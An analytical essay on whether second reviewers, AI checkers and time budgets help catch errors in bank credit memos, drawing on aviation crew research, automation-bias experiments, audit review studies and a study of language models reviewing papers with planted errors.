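In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt and colleagues argue that CRM training often falls well short of this. Some airlines treat it as a formality, using lectures or online modules that people complete alone, although its purpose is to improve teamwork. In many companies, pilots design the courses without help from specialists in training or psychology. Regulators have added topics after accidents, but they give little guidance on what to teach about each one. The paper is both a review and a position paper. Its authors include captains and CRM trainers, and they chose the literature without a fixed search procedure. It is therefore better evidence of the problems experienced trainers see than of how common those problems are.

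The passenger fatality rate on US airlines fell as CRM spread, from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures quoted by the NTSB. But aircraft, procedures and other training changed over the same period, so the decline doesn't show how much CRM contributed.

Accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. The NTSB's 37 cases over 13 years amount to about 28 per decade. If CRM had prevented a quarter of them, there would have been about 21, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven. The NTSB also dropped classroom CRM training from its analysis because more than 90% of the entries were identical, so it could not compare trained and untrained crews within the 37 accidents.

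## Whether a second reviewer catches what the first one missed

Whether a bank should pay for a second reviewer depends partly on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. If the first reviewer of a credit memo misses 30% of the errors, a second might find most of those or none of them.

Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0, an error that the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second to find. At a correlation of 1, they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

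m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first part is what chance alone would produce, just as two coins both land heads a quarter of the time. The second part is the covariance, which measures how much more often the misses coincide than they would by chance. With m = 30% and five errors in the memo:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Errors left out of 5 | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
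| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 0.45 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.98 | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 1.5 | 0% |

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. In the emissions experiment, participants missed 18% of wrong digits, about 23% of figures from the wrong year or scope, and 69% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If a document contained equal numbers of each, one reviewer would miss 37% of the errors. Two working separately would both miss 19%, compared with 13% if their misses were unrelated. They would both miss 3% of the wrong digits but 48% of the errors about rules, so a second reviewer is least likely to catch what the first one missed when the error is about the rules.

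### Pairs and individuals in a flight simulation

In another experiment for NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. She used the same flight task as in her comparison of students with and without an aid. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch the gauges and the map while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. Over four flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

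Participants made an average of 1.85 out of six possible omission errors and 3.25 out of six commission errors. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), describes pairs and individuals as equally likely to make both kinds of error.

The NASA report does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals, but we can estimate them by assuming that each member of a pair missed events at the same rate as someone flying alone, and that their misses were unrelated. Under those assumptions, the overall average of 1.85 omission errors would mean about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. For commission errors, the averages would be about 3.9 for individuals and 2.6 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected differences that large. It would have had only about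 an even chance of detecting differences half that size, so a moderate advantage for pairs remains possible.

The result also doesn't show that the two students overlooked the same things. A co-pilot busy with multiplication may hardly have looked at the gauges. Co-pilots who noticed an abnormal gauge had to tell the pilot quickly, because it returned to normal after ten seconds. The second reviewer of a memo has more time, doesn't have to handle a joystick or do arithmetic while she reads, and can write her objection down. The students also had no training in working as a crew.

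Professional crews may not do much better. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) lists a 2001 study of such crews by Mosier and colleagues among those that found teams no better than individuals at detecting autopilot failures. However, Skitka mentions that the parallel NASA experiment with pilots tested only two-person crews. If that is the study Mosier and colleagues published, the single pilots must have come from other experiments, and differences between the experiments could have hidden a benefit of working in pairs.

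Skitka also varied what she told the students beforehand:

| Instruction before the flights | Commission errors out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and people tend to make these two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only teaching students about the two kinds of error significantly reduced how often they followed the aid's wrong instructions. Telling them that they must check did not, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Students who had learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they made as many omission errors as the others. Perhaps omission errors didn't fall because nothing on the screen reminds people to look for an event that the aid has missed, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check. The flights took place right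 after the lesson, so we don't know how long the improvement would last.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

People often put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka describes, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

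*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), an earlier paper by Cymek, tested this with people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team's performance to count, checked the system less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person. But when partners expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures.

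Loafing of this size shouldn't by itself cancel the benefit of a partner. If someone working alone catches 70% of failures, someone who catches 25% fewer because of loafing would catch 52.5%. Two such people would still catch 77% between them if their misses were unrelated. So either the partners in the experiment also missed many of the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage.

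### What the second reviewer has already seen

Reviewers in an office usually work one after the other, and the second often sees the first one's comments or approval. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether this matters. Participants searched blurred images, modelled on breast X-rays, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only 10% of the 320 images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The supposed teammates' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

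In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspectors did not see any of the first inspection. First inspectors found 50% of the targets and second inspectors found 46%, compared with 40% for people working alone, so there was no sign of loafing. Together, the two inspectors found 71%. They would have found 73% if their misses had been unrelated, so the correlation between their misses was close to zero.

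The teams also raised more false alarms, 3.0 on average compared with 1.6 for individuals, and together spent about twice as long on each image. Cymek did not test individuals who searched for twice as long, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the second person. A bank could also give its first reviewer more time for each memo by assigning that person fewer memos.

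In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed the first inspector had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and to miss all nine targets in the rest. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9) and raised far fewer false alarms. They found 34% of the nine unmarked targets, compared with 36% for people working alone and 44% for first inspectors, but these differences could be due to chance.

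Combined scores were about the same in both experiments, at around two-thirds of the targets in the last quarter. However, second inspectors never saw the marks of the real first inspectors whose results Cymek combined with theirs. The experiment therefore does not show how well a real team would do if the second inspector saw everything the first had marked and missed.

Seeing a partner's decisions did more harm when people were also busy with other tasks. In earlier experiments that Cymek summarises, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the verdicts of a very reliable first inspector checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects, while those who did not see the verdicts kept up their effort. Whether or not the second inspector saw the verdicts, the two inspectors together still found more defects than one person working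 alone.

The most relevant study for document review that Cymek describes is a 1997 laboratory experiment by Conte and Jacobs. The second person to check a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. Spending less time makes some sense, because a good first reviewer leaves fewer errors to find, but firms add a second reviewer to find those remaining errors.

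People can miss more defects when they check after a reliable machine, just as they can after a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot that had marked 91 of the 96 defects. Of the five defects the robot missed, students working alone found 4.2 on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards, so those who followed the robot probably looked less attentively.

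The robot was still very useful. A student and the robot together missed an average of 1.7 of the 96 defects. A student working alone who missed defects at the same rate throughout would have missed about 15.

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, but a systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single ones. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that the practice ranges from separate verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what to expect, and that the paperwork may not show which took place. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of one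 of the seven items on a double check. The weak evidence may therefore reflect poor checks rather than a limit on what a second person can find.

### Review by seniors, managers and partners

Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the traditional audit process, in which junior staff do the work and write down their conclusion, then a senior, a manager and a partner review it in turn, mostly from the working papers. Every reviewer therefore starts with someone else's answer, and the manager and partner also know that a colleague has approved it.

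Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, summarise experiments in which researchers planted errors in working papers. Reviewers rarely found more than half of them, even in simplified settings. One exception was industry specialists, who caught 75% of errors common in their industry. Seniors were better at finding mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum or a miscopied number, and managers were better at finding conceptual ones, such as misinterpreting the result of an audit test.

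Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, combined the results of seniors and managers who had worked separately, and found that their different strengths complemented each other. Such differences can even make two reviewers' misses negatively correlated. For example, suppose a senior catches 70% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, while a manager does the reverse. If a file contains equal numbers of both, each catches half of the errors, but most of the errors each one misses are of the type the other is better at catching.

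| Who reviews the file | Errors missed by both |
| --- | --- |
| Two seniors | 29% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated misses | 25% |
| A senior and a manager | 21% |

If the senior checked only for mechanical errors and the manager only for conceptual ones, only one person would look for each error, and in this example 30% would get through. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, tested this division of labour with 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm. Reviewers who looked for one kind of error took longer and had a higher error rate than those who looked for everything.

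A second reviewer also can't rely on the first one's confidence to decide where to look, because *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors. This was as true of seniors as of junior staff.

AI drafting could make reviewers more alike in experience. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had first prepared basic audit work caught more of the planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed it. If software prepares all the working papers, new auditors may never get that practice, and several of them reviewing the same file may miss the same errors.

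Finding an error is also of little use if the reviewer doesn't report it. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, more than 190 auditors considered whether to report an error they had discovered after the formal review. They were more willing to report a colleague's error if their office treated mistakes as something to learn from than if it assigned blame. This effect appeared for mechanical errors but not conceptual ones, and it did not appear for the auditors' own errors. A second reviewer may likewise hesitate to report that the first one approved a bad memo.

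Audits of listed American companies have a further safeguard, the engagement quality review. Before the audit firm issues its report, an experienced auditor from outside the team has to review the team's significant judgements and agree that the report can go out. This reviewer has no work of her own to defend. But she reads the team's documents and discusses them with the partner in charge, so she sees their conclusions before forming her own. It is hard to study how many errors these reviews catch, because outsiders generally can't observe audit review. *Audit Engagement Review* therefore uses errors in published audit reports as an indirect measure.

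### Three approvals for one payment

Banks often apply a "four-eyes" rule, under which one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it. Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, with three people, for a payment in August 2020. It meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it paid off the entire $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the bank could recover about $500 million that lenders had not returned.

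Staff had to tick three boxes in the payment software to stop it from repaying the loan itself. According to the court decision quoted in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, all three employees wrongly believed that ticking one box was enough. If three people each independently miss 30% of errors, only 2.7% of errors get past all of them. But the second and third approvals added nothing here, because all three employees checked the screen against the same mistaken belief.

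This is only one failure, but a credit memo could go wrong in the same way. If a bank has taught both reviewers that leases never count as debt, they will probably both approve a debt ratio that wrongly omits them, even if neither sees the other's comments. A reviewer from the legal department who has read the loan agreement would be more likely to object.

### A second AI model as checker

A second AI model is cheaper than a second person and doesn't tire after thirty memos. Whether it helps depends on what the bank asks it to do and which errors it misses. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two AI models to review them. The errors were numbers in a paper's summary that contradicted its results, reversed conclusions, or false descriptions of a figure. Alharbi checked that a reviewer could in principle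 detect each one.

Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large found 12.1% of the errors when Alharbi asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the instructions also told them to cross-check numbers and claims. Both models are old and much weaker than today's best, so a current model would probably find far more. Asking for specific checks may still help, because a current model asked only for its opinion of a memo might comment on the argument without recomputing the ratios.

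The two models also had different weaknesses. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers in an ordinary review and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. As a second reviewer, Pixtral-Large would therefore have caught about a third of the contradictory numbers that Qwen2.5-VL missed, while Qwen2.5-VL would have added almost nothing to Pixtral-Large's review. In ordinary reviews, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the paper's table shows it rising. Alharbi suggests that combining different models may work better than using one, but did not test this.

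For the wholesaler's memo, the most useful checker would be a model that does not share the drafting tool's mistakes. A second copy of the same tool might well misread the lease clause again. Even a different model would have trouble finding the supermarket chain from the draft alone, so the bank would need to provide the accounts too. We can't judge from Alharbi's experiment how well this works, because the planted errors all contradicted something in the paper rather than leaving something out.

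An AI checker can also raise false flags. In Alharbi's experiment, half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model had never received. Investigating every such comment about a memo could take more time than the checker saves.

An AI checker could also make the human reviewer less careful. Suppose she catches 70% of errors on her own, and the bank adds an AI checker that finds 22% before she starts. If her catch rate on the remaining errors falls to about 61%, the memo ends up with as many errors as before. If her catch rate falls by 18 percentage points, as it did among the students who worked after the robot, the AI would have to find more than 37% of the errors for the memo to end up with fewer. A model that found 80% would leave fewer errors than she did alone, even if she then caught none of the rest.

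The bank could instead run the AI after the reviewer has finished, so that she can't rely on its marks. In Cymek's experiments, first inspectors did not reduce their effort when they knew someone would check after them. But they thought the second inspector was a person, and a reviewer who expects an excellent AI to catch whatever she misses may behave differently.

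## How time pressure differs between cockpit and desk

What reviewers find in a memo depends on how much time they have, however many of them there are. Pilots are often short of time too, but "time pressure" can mean having only seconds to act before something goes wrong, several tasks that need attention in the same few minutes, or a limited number of hours or a deadline for finishing.

| Pressure | In the cockpit | At the desk |
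| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds to act before harm | The speed falls too low close to the ground | Rare, because a wrong figure does no harm until someone uses the memo |
| Competing tasks | Radio calls, checklists and computer entries during a descent | Emails and other memos, most of which can wait |
| Hours or a deadline | The airline's schedule | The hours allowed for a review, the credit committee's meeting or a filing date |

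In flight, time pressure usually comes from competing tasks, which are dangerous because a crew may have only seconds to correct a mistake. In document review, it comes mainly from budgets and deadlines. Some reviews are more urgent, such as when an investment analyst has to publish a note within minutes of a company's results.

An aircraft keeps moving while its pilots are busy, so if they are talking when they should be making a callout, they miss the moment for it. The reviewer of the wholesaler's memo can stop, open the accounts tomorrow and find the same interest figure there. But because she doesn't have to open them at any set time, she can put it off all week, and by the time the memo is due she may only have time to approve it.

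Crews can sometimes gain time by turning down last-minute changes from air traffic control or, on the ground, by setting the parking brake to create a safe pause, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's 2014 guide.

### Busy phases of a flight

The guide also analyses 188 reports of monitoring errors from pilots at a large US airline. About two-thirds of the errors happened while the aircraft was climbing, descending, approaching or landing. However, pilots may be more likely to report errors that controllers can see, such as flying through an assigned altitude, and those happen mostly in climbs and descents.

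Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, cite an earlier analysis of 200 incident reports. In 89% of the monitoring errors, pilots were also doing another task, and in 30% a crew member was programming the flight computer. To tell how much such tasks raise the risk of a monitoring error, we would need to know how much of a normal flight pilots spend on them.

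In *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt (1998) examined 107 incidents that involved competing tasks. Pilots neglected monitoring, either of the aircraft or of the other pilot, in 69% of cases. Communication was the most common distraction, contributing to 68 of the incidents. Most of the conversations were about the flight, but many could have waited.

Their explanation is that people can combine two tasks reliably only if at least one has become largely automatic. An experienced pilot can fly by hand while talking, but programming a computer and checking an altitude both need conscious attention. An interruption can also cause errors after it ends. For example, a crew that has to report passing 3,000 feet may forget to do so after dealing with a traffic alert at 4,500 feet.

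The standard advice is to move other work to quieter phases. Crews can get the weather, discuss the approach and enter it into the computer while still cruising. At US Airways, according to Sumwalt and colleagues, crews who briefed the approach after starting their descent made 1.6 times as many errors in the rest of the flight as crews who briefed it earlier. Some late-briefing crews may have been late because the flight was already going badly, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra errors.

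The advice also allows pilots to relax during quiet stretches by taking turns monitoring, as long as each tells the other when he stops. In the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, both should concentrate on the altitude.

A bank could copy part of this by having the reviewer read the wholesaler's loan agreement in a quiet week before the end of the quarter. The rule about the last 1,000 feet would be harder to copy, because reviewing a memo has no stage that everyone knows is dangerous and that always comes at a known time.

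### Continuing a plan when conditions change

Berman and Dismukes (2006), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Pressing the Approach*, describe two patterns from a NASA study of 19 airline accidents. Plan continuation bias, which they saw in at least nine of the accidents, is a tendency to stick with the original plan even when changed circumstances call for a new one. Snowballing workload occurs when work creates more work at an increasing rate.

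In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 approached Burbank, California, too high and too fast. At 1,000 feet above the runway, where the airline's procedures called for a stable approach, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The first officer saw that the aircraft was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft landed at 182 knots, more than 40 knots too fast, ran through a fence at the end of the runway and crossed a street. Two passengers were seriously hurt.

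Continuing the approach also made it harder for the pilots to judge whether it could work. Slowing the aircraft and getting it down took up most of their attention, and the captain said afterwards that he'd had no idea how fast they were going.

In 1999, an American Airlines crew continued their approach to Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm reached the airport. They learned about the storm gradually, through radio reports of shifting winds, heavy rain and falling visibility. Because they were overloaded, they forgot to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake after landing. The workload also led them to leave the landing checklist unfinished, so they missed the step that should have caught the error. The aircraft ran off the runway at high speed, and 11 people died.

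Berman and Dismukes think almost any experienced crew could have made similar decisions with the same information. Past approaches that ended safely make the risk seem acceptable, and abandoning a landing is sure to use extra time and fuel, while continuing has only a small chance of disaster. Berman and Dismukes suggest that crews discuss early what would show that their plan is failing and whether they would notice in time.

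Suppose a memo recommends lending to the wholesaler, the credit committee meets at four o'clock, and at three the reviewer discovers how much the wholesaler depends on the supermarket chain. If she redoes the sales forecast, she will certainly miss the meeting, while the chance that the chain leaves may be small. She might add a sentence about customer concentration and keep the recommendation. This is only an analogy, since the accident study did not cover office work. But both crews could have abandoned their landings and didn't, so we shouldn't assume that a reviewer will stop just because she can.

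### Budgets of hours in auditing

Audit firms usually set both an hours budget and a deadline for each piece of work. In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, senior auditors reported that deadlines pressured them more often than budgets did, and most found deadlines more stressful. Yet both seniors and junior staff associated budgets more strongly with reduced audit quality. Perhaps this is because an auditor can meet a deadline by working late, but the extra hours would exceed the budget.

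Auditors can appear to meet an impossible time budget either by signing off a step they haven't completed or by recording fewer hours than the work took. In *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) surveyed auditors at the four largest firms in the UK and used these two practices as their indicators of dysfunctional behaviour.

According to *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), dysfunctional behaviour became sharply more frequent as auditors came to see their budgets as nearly unattainable. Cutting two hours might therefore do little harm if the budget is generous, but could lead people to skip checks if it is already tight.

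*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) covers 26 papers on auditing. One of them, a Swedish survey, linked both tighter budgets and more clients per auditor to lower quality. Other papers suggest that mild time pressure does not impair auditors' performance but greater pressure does, and that experienced auditors make fewer errors under pressure.

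Underreporting hours can worsen time pressure in later years. *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-off* points out that the practice may produce budgets nobody can meet, which could lead auditors to sign off work they haven't done. If a task takes 25 hours and the auditor records the budgeted 20, her manager has no reason to allow more next year. The pressure builds much as it does when workload snowballs in a cockpit, but over years rather than minutes.

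Much of this evidence comes from surveys, in which auditors may not admit to skipping work or may blame the budget for it. It also concerns ordinary audits, not the review of AI drafts. Still, it suggests that reviewers may miss errors for reasons that have little to do with trust in machines. An auditor who signs off an unfinished check knows she hasn't finished it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbot users, who may accept plausible answers quickly to save time rather than because they trust them. Teaching people about automation bias probably wouldn't help much if they skip checks to save time.

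### Time limits and AI advice

People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Adjusting takes effort, so Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time would reduce anchoring on an AI's answers. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. The workers first practised on 15 students and were told the AI was 85% accurate. They then saw the AI's predictions for 36 more students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide for each one.

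For eight of these students, the researchers replaced the AI's correct prediction with the wrong one. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other questions, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time with either time limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general. The estimated effect of extra time on rejecting wrong predictions is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per additional second.

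Participants also couldn't move on until the time was up, whereas a reviewer given another hour for a memo may spend it on something else.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Overall accuracy was about 61%, much the same as when everyone had 18 seconds per question. The most interesting cases were those where the AI was both unsure and wrong:

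| Group | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
| --- | --- |
| No AI, 25 seconds | 62% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 36% |
| AI, 25 seconds | 38% |
| AI, 25 seconds, and told that the AI was unsure | 44% |

Seven extra seconds alone made little difference. Participants did better when they also knew the AI was unsure, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its answer.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used logic puzzles in which participants chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a wrong one 20% of the time, and an acceptable but inferior one, worth half a point, 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

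| Without timer → with timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or inferior advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | not applicable |
| AI's answer shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's answer was shown first, the timer made people follow much more bad advice. Their scores hardly fell, because most of the advice was good, and they worked almost twice as fast. A manager who looked only at speed and average quality would probably be pleased. The result would look worse if the cases where the AI was wrong were the most costly.

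In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, a timer appeared in every other five-minute block. After participants had worked with the timer, they stayed fast even in blocks without it. A reviewer might likewise carry habits from the end of the quarter into quieter weeks, although the experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

Professionals have shown a similar but milder pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. Experts switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one from the AI about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI still improved their estimates and reduced the harm from the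 time limit.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), by the same group, measured how far experts moved their estimates towards the AI's. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway, a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one.

Other studies have found that time pressure makes people rely on AI less. This could depend on which answer people start from, because people in a hurry may stay even closer to their first answer. The starting point may also explain some of the differences between the experiments on professionals. Swaroop and colleagues summarise research by Cao and colleagues that would fit this explanation. People who had already answered usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to revise.

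In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In one condition they earned a bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds. Among participants who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, this limit made them worse both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. Sticking to first answers doesn't fully explain this result, because it should have made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

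Participants with a 30-second limit took 20 seconds on average, while people without a limit took 30. Haduong and Smith therefore attribute the drop to rushing. The limit could also explain part of it by shortening the slowest answers, which lowers the average even if nobody rushes the rest.

A reviewer starts from the AI's draft, so the groups who saw the AI's answer first are the closest comparison. But a limit of seconds per question is closer to the pressure in a cockpit than to a desk deadline measured in hours. A reviewer with half an hour for a whole memo can decide which figures to check and which to skip.

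Two studies with longer tasks suggest that people check less when time is short. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had about 20 minutes to work with AI answers about research papers. Over half mentioned lack of time as an obstacle, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more" as a result. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that some programmers at hackathons, which are short software-building competitions, preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces but accepted larger, less examined pieces when time ran short. Both findings rely on what participants said, without a comparison group that had more time.

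### When drafting takes three minutes

AI can make time pressure worse by speeding up only part of the work. Suppose an analyst used to spend six hours drafting the wholesaler's memo and a colleague spent two hours checking it, a quarter of the total. If a tool drafts the memo in three minutes and the check still takes two hours, checking takes up nearly all of the time, and any further saving has to come from the check.

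A 70% cut from the original eight hours would leave enough time for a full two-hour check. A 90% cut would leave 48 minutes, with 45 available for the check. In an eight-hour day, the tool could produce 160 drafts, but one reviewer could fully check only four.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* gives a more extreme example, in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. The example is hypothetical and comes from Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business. Hall says this would take longer than the old way, but that depends on how long the old way took. More broadly, he argues that firms have a commercial incentive to advertise the three minutes and leave out the hours of checking.

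In the same article, Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer says that people who are rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. When the firm surveyed 230 US bank professionals about AI risks, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, and 27% named misaligned incentives. These risks overlap if a bank rewards reviewers for finishing quickly.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a short review can miss. Suppose the memo contains 40 figures and tracing one to its source takes three minutes. Tracing them all takes two hours. A reviewer with 30 minutes can trace ten, and if she picks them at random, she will find a quarter of the errors on average, even if she never misses an error in a figure she traces. In general:

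expected catch rate = (figures traced ÷ all figures) × catch rate on traced figures

If four of the 40 figures are wrong and she traces perfectly:

| Time | Figures traced | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 1 | 30% |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 2 | 5% |
| 90 minutes | 30 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 120 minutes | 40 | 4 | 0% |

If a tenth of the figures in a memo are wrong, a reviewer with half an hour has a 30% chance of finding no errors. She might reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that the draft is good.

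Three minutes per check is a plausible assumption. In *U-Lens* (2026), 18 participants each checked five statements in AI-written texts. A check took 3.5 minutes on average with simple labels showing how well supported each sentence was, and 2.7 minutes with a more elaborate tool. Participants spent about another minute per check planning what to do. They were 18 to 26 years old and checked general-knowledge texts, so a banker with direct links to the accounts may be faster, and one who has to interpret a loan agreement may be much slower.

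The reviewer could instead spend 45 seconds on each of the 40 figures. This would be better than tracing ten if a quick look catches more than 25% of errors. It might well catch that share of wrong digits, since the online workers in the emissions experiment caught most of those in under a minute. However, they already had the source table in front of them. A quick look is less likely to reveal that the draft uses the wrong definition of debt.

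She can also trace the figures that determine whether the loan is safe, such as earnings, debt and interest, rather than choosing at random. If there are ten of these, she would still find only about a quarter of all errors if errors are spread evenly, but she would find every error in the figures that matter most. She has to know which figures those are, and tracing them does not help with missing content. To find the supermarket chain, she would have to read the notes to the accounts, and even the two-hour budget leaves no time for that.

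## How reviewers learn whether they missed something

A reviewer who traces 10 of a memo's 40 figures and finds no errors can't tell whether the other 30 are also correct. Unless someone later finds an error and tells her, she will probably trace 10 figures again next time.

### What useful feedback looks like

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for exposing experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein, known for studying their successes, mostly agreed on which professional intuitions deserve trust. They found that skill requires an environment with reliable cues, and prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A reviewer therefore needs to learn of a missed error while she still remembers how she did the check, and the feedback has to identify a particular decision. Her own confidence is no substitute, because people often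 feel as sure of their wrong judgements as of their right ones.

Checking the wholesaler's interest against its accounts easily meets the condition about cues, because the accounts contain the right number. Predicting whether the wholesaler will default is much harder. Kahneman and Klein consider even personal lending a poor environment for learning, because few borrowers default, and they recommend leaving those decisions to algorithms. Better feedback could therefore make a reviewer very good at finding wrong figures without making her much better at predicting defaults.

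A person can be skilled at one task and not at another. According to Kahneman and Klein, auditors who are good with hard data, such as the money customers owe, may do much worse with signs of fraud. Finance professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements may gain confidence from it and then be overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

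Feedback can also be misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment "kind" if what people see while learning matches the cases they will judge later, and "wicked" if the two differ systematically. Their main example is a manager who hires people based on a test, and several of the manager's problems have a counterpart in document review:

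| Problem | Hiring manager | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some cases stay hidden | Never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Sees the errors she caught but not the ones she missed |
| The cases change without notice | The best candidates stop applying | A software update removes the simple errors but not the misapplied rules |
| The decision changes the outcome | New staff do well because they get special treatment | The bank tightens the covenants after her warning, the borrower survives, and the warning looks unnecessary |

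Not knowing which errors she missed could lead a reviewer to check the wrong things. Suppose her drafts contain as many misapplied rules as wrong digits, and she catches 31% of the misapplied rules and 82% of the wrong digits, the rates from the emissions experiment. Wrong digits would make up 73% of the errors she knows about. She might conclude that the tool mostly gets digits wrong and spend even less time checking the rules.

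### What pilots find out

Pilots learn about some mistakes within seconds. If a pilot misjudges the flare, in which the nose comes up just before touchdown, the landing is hard. If an aircraft flies through its assigned altitude, the instruments show it and an air traffic controller may call.

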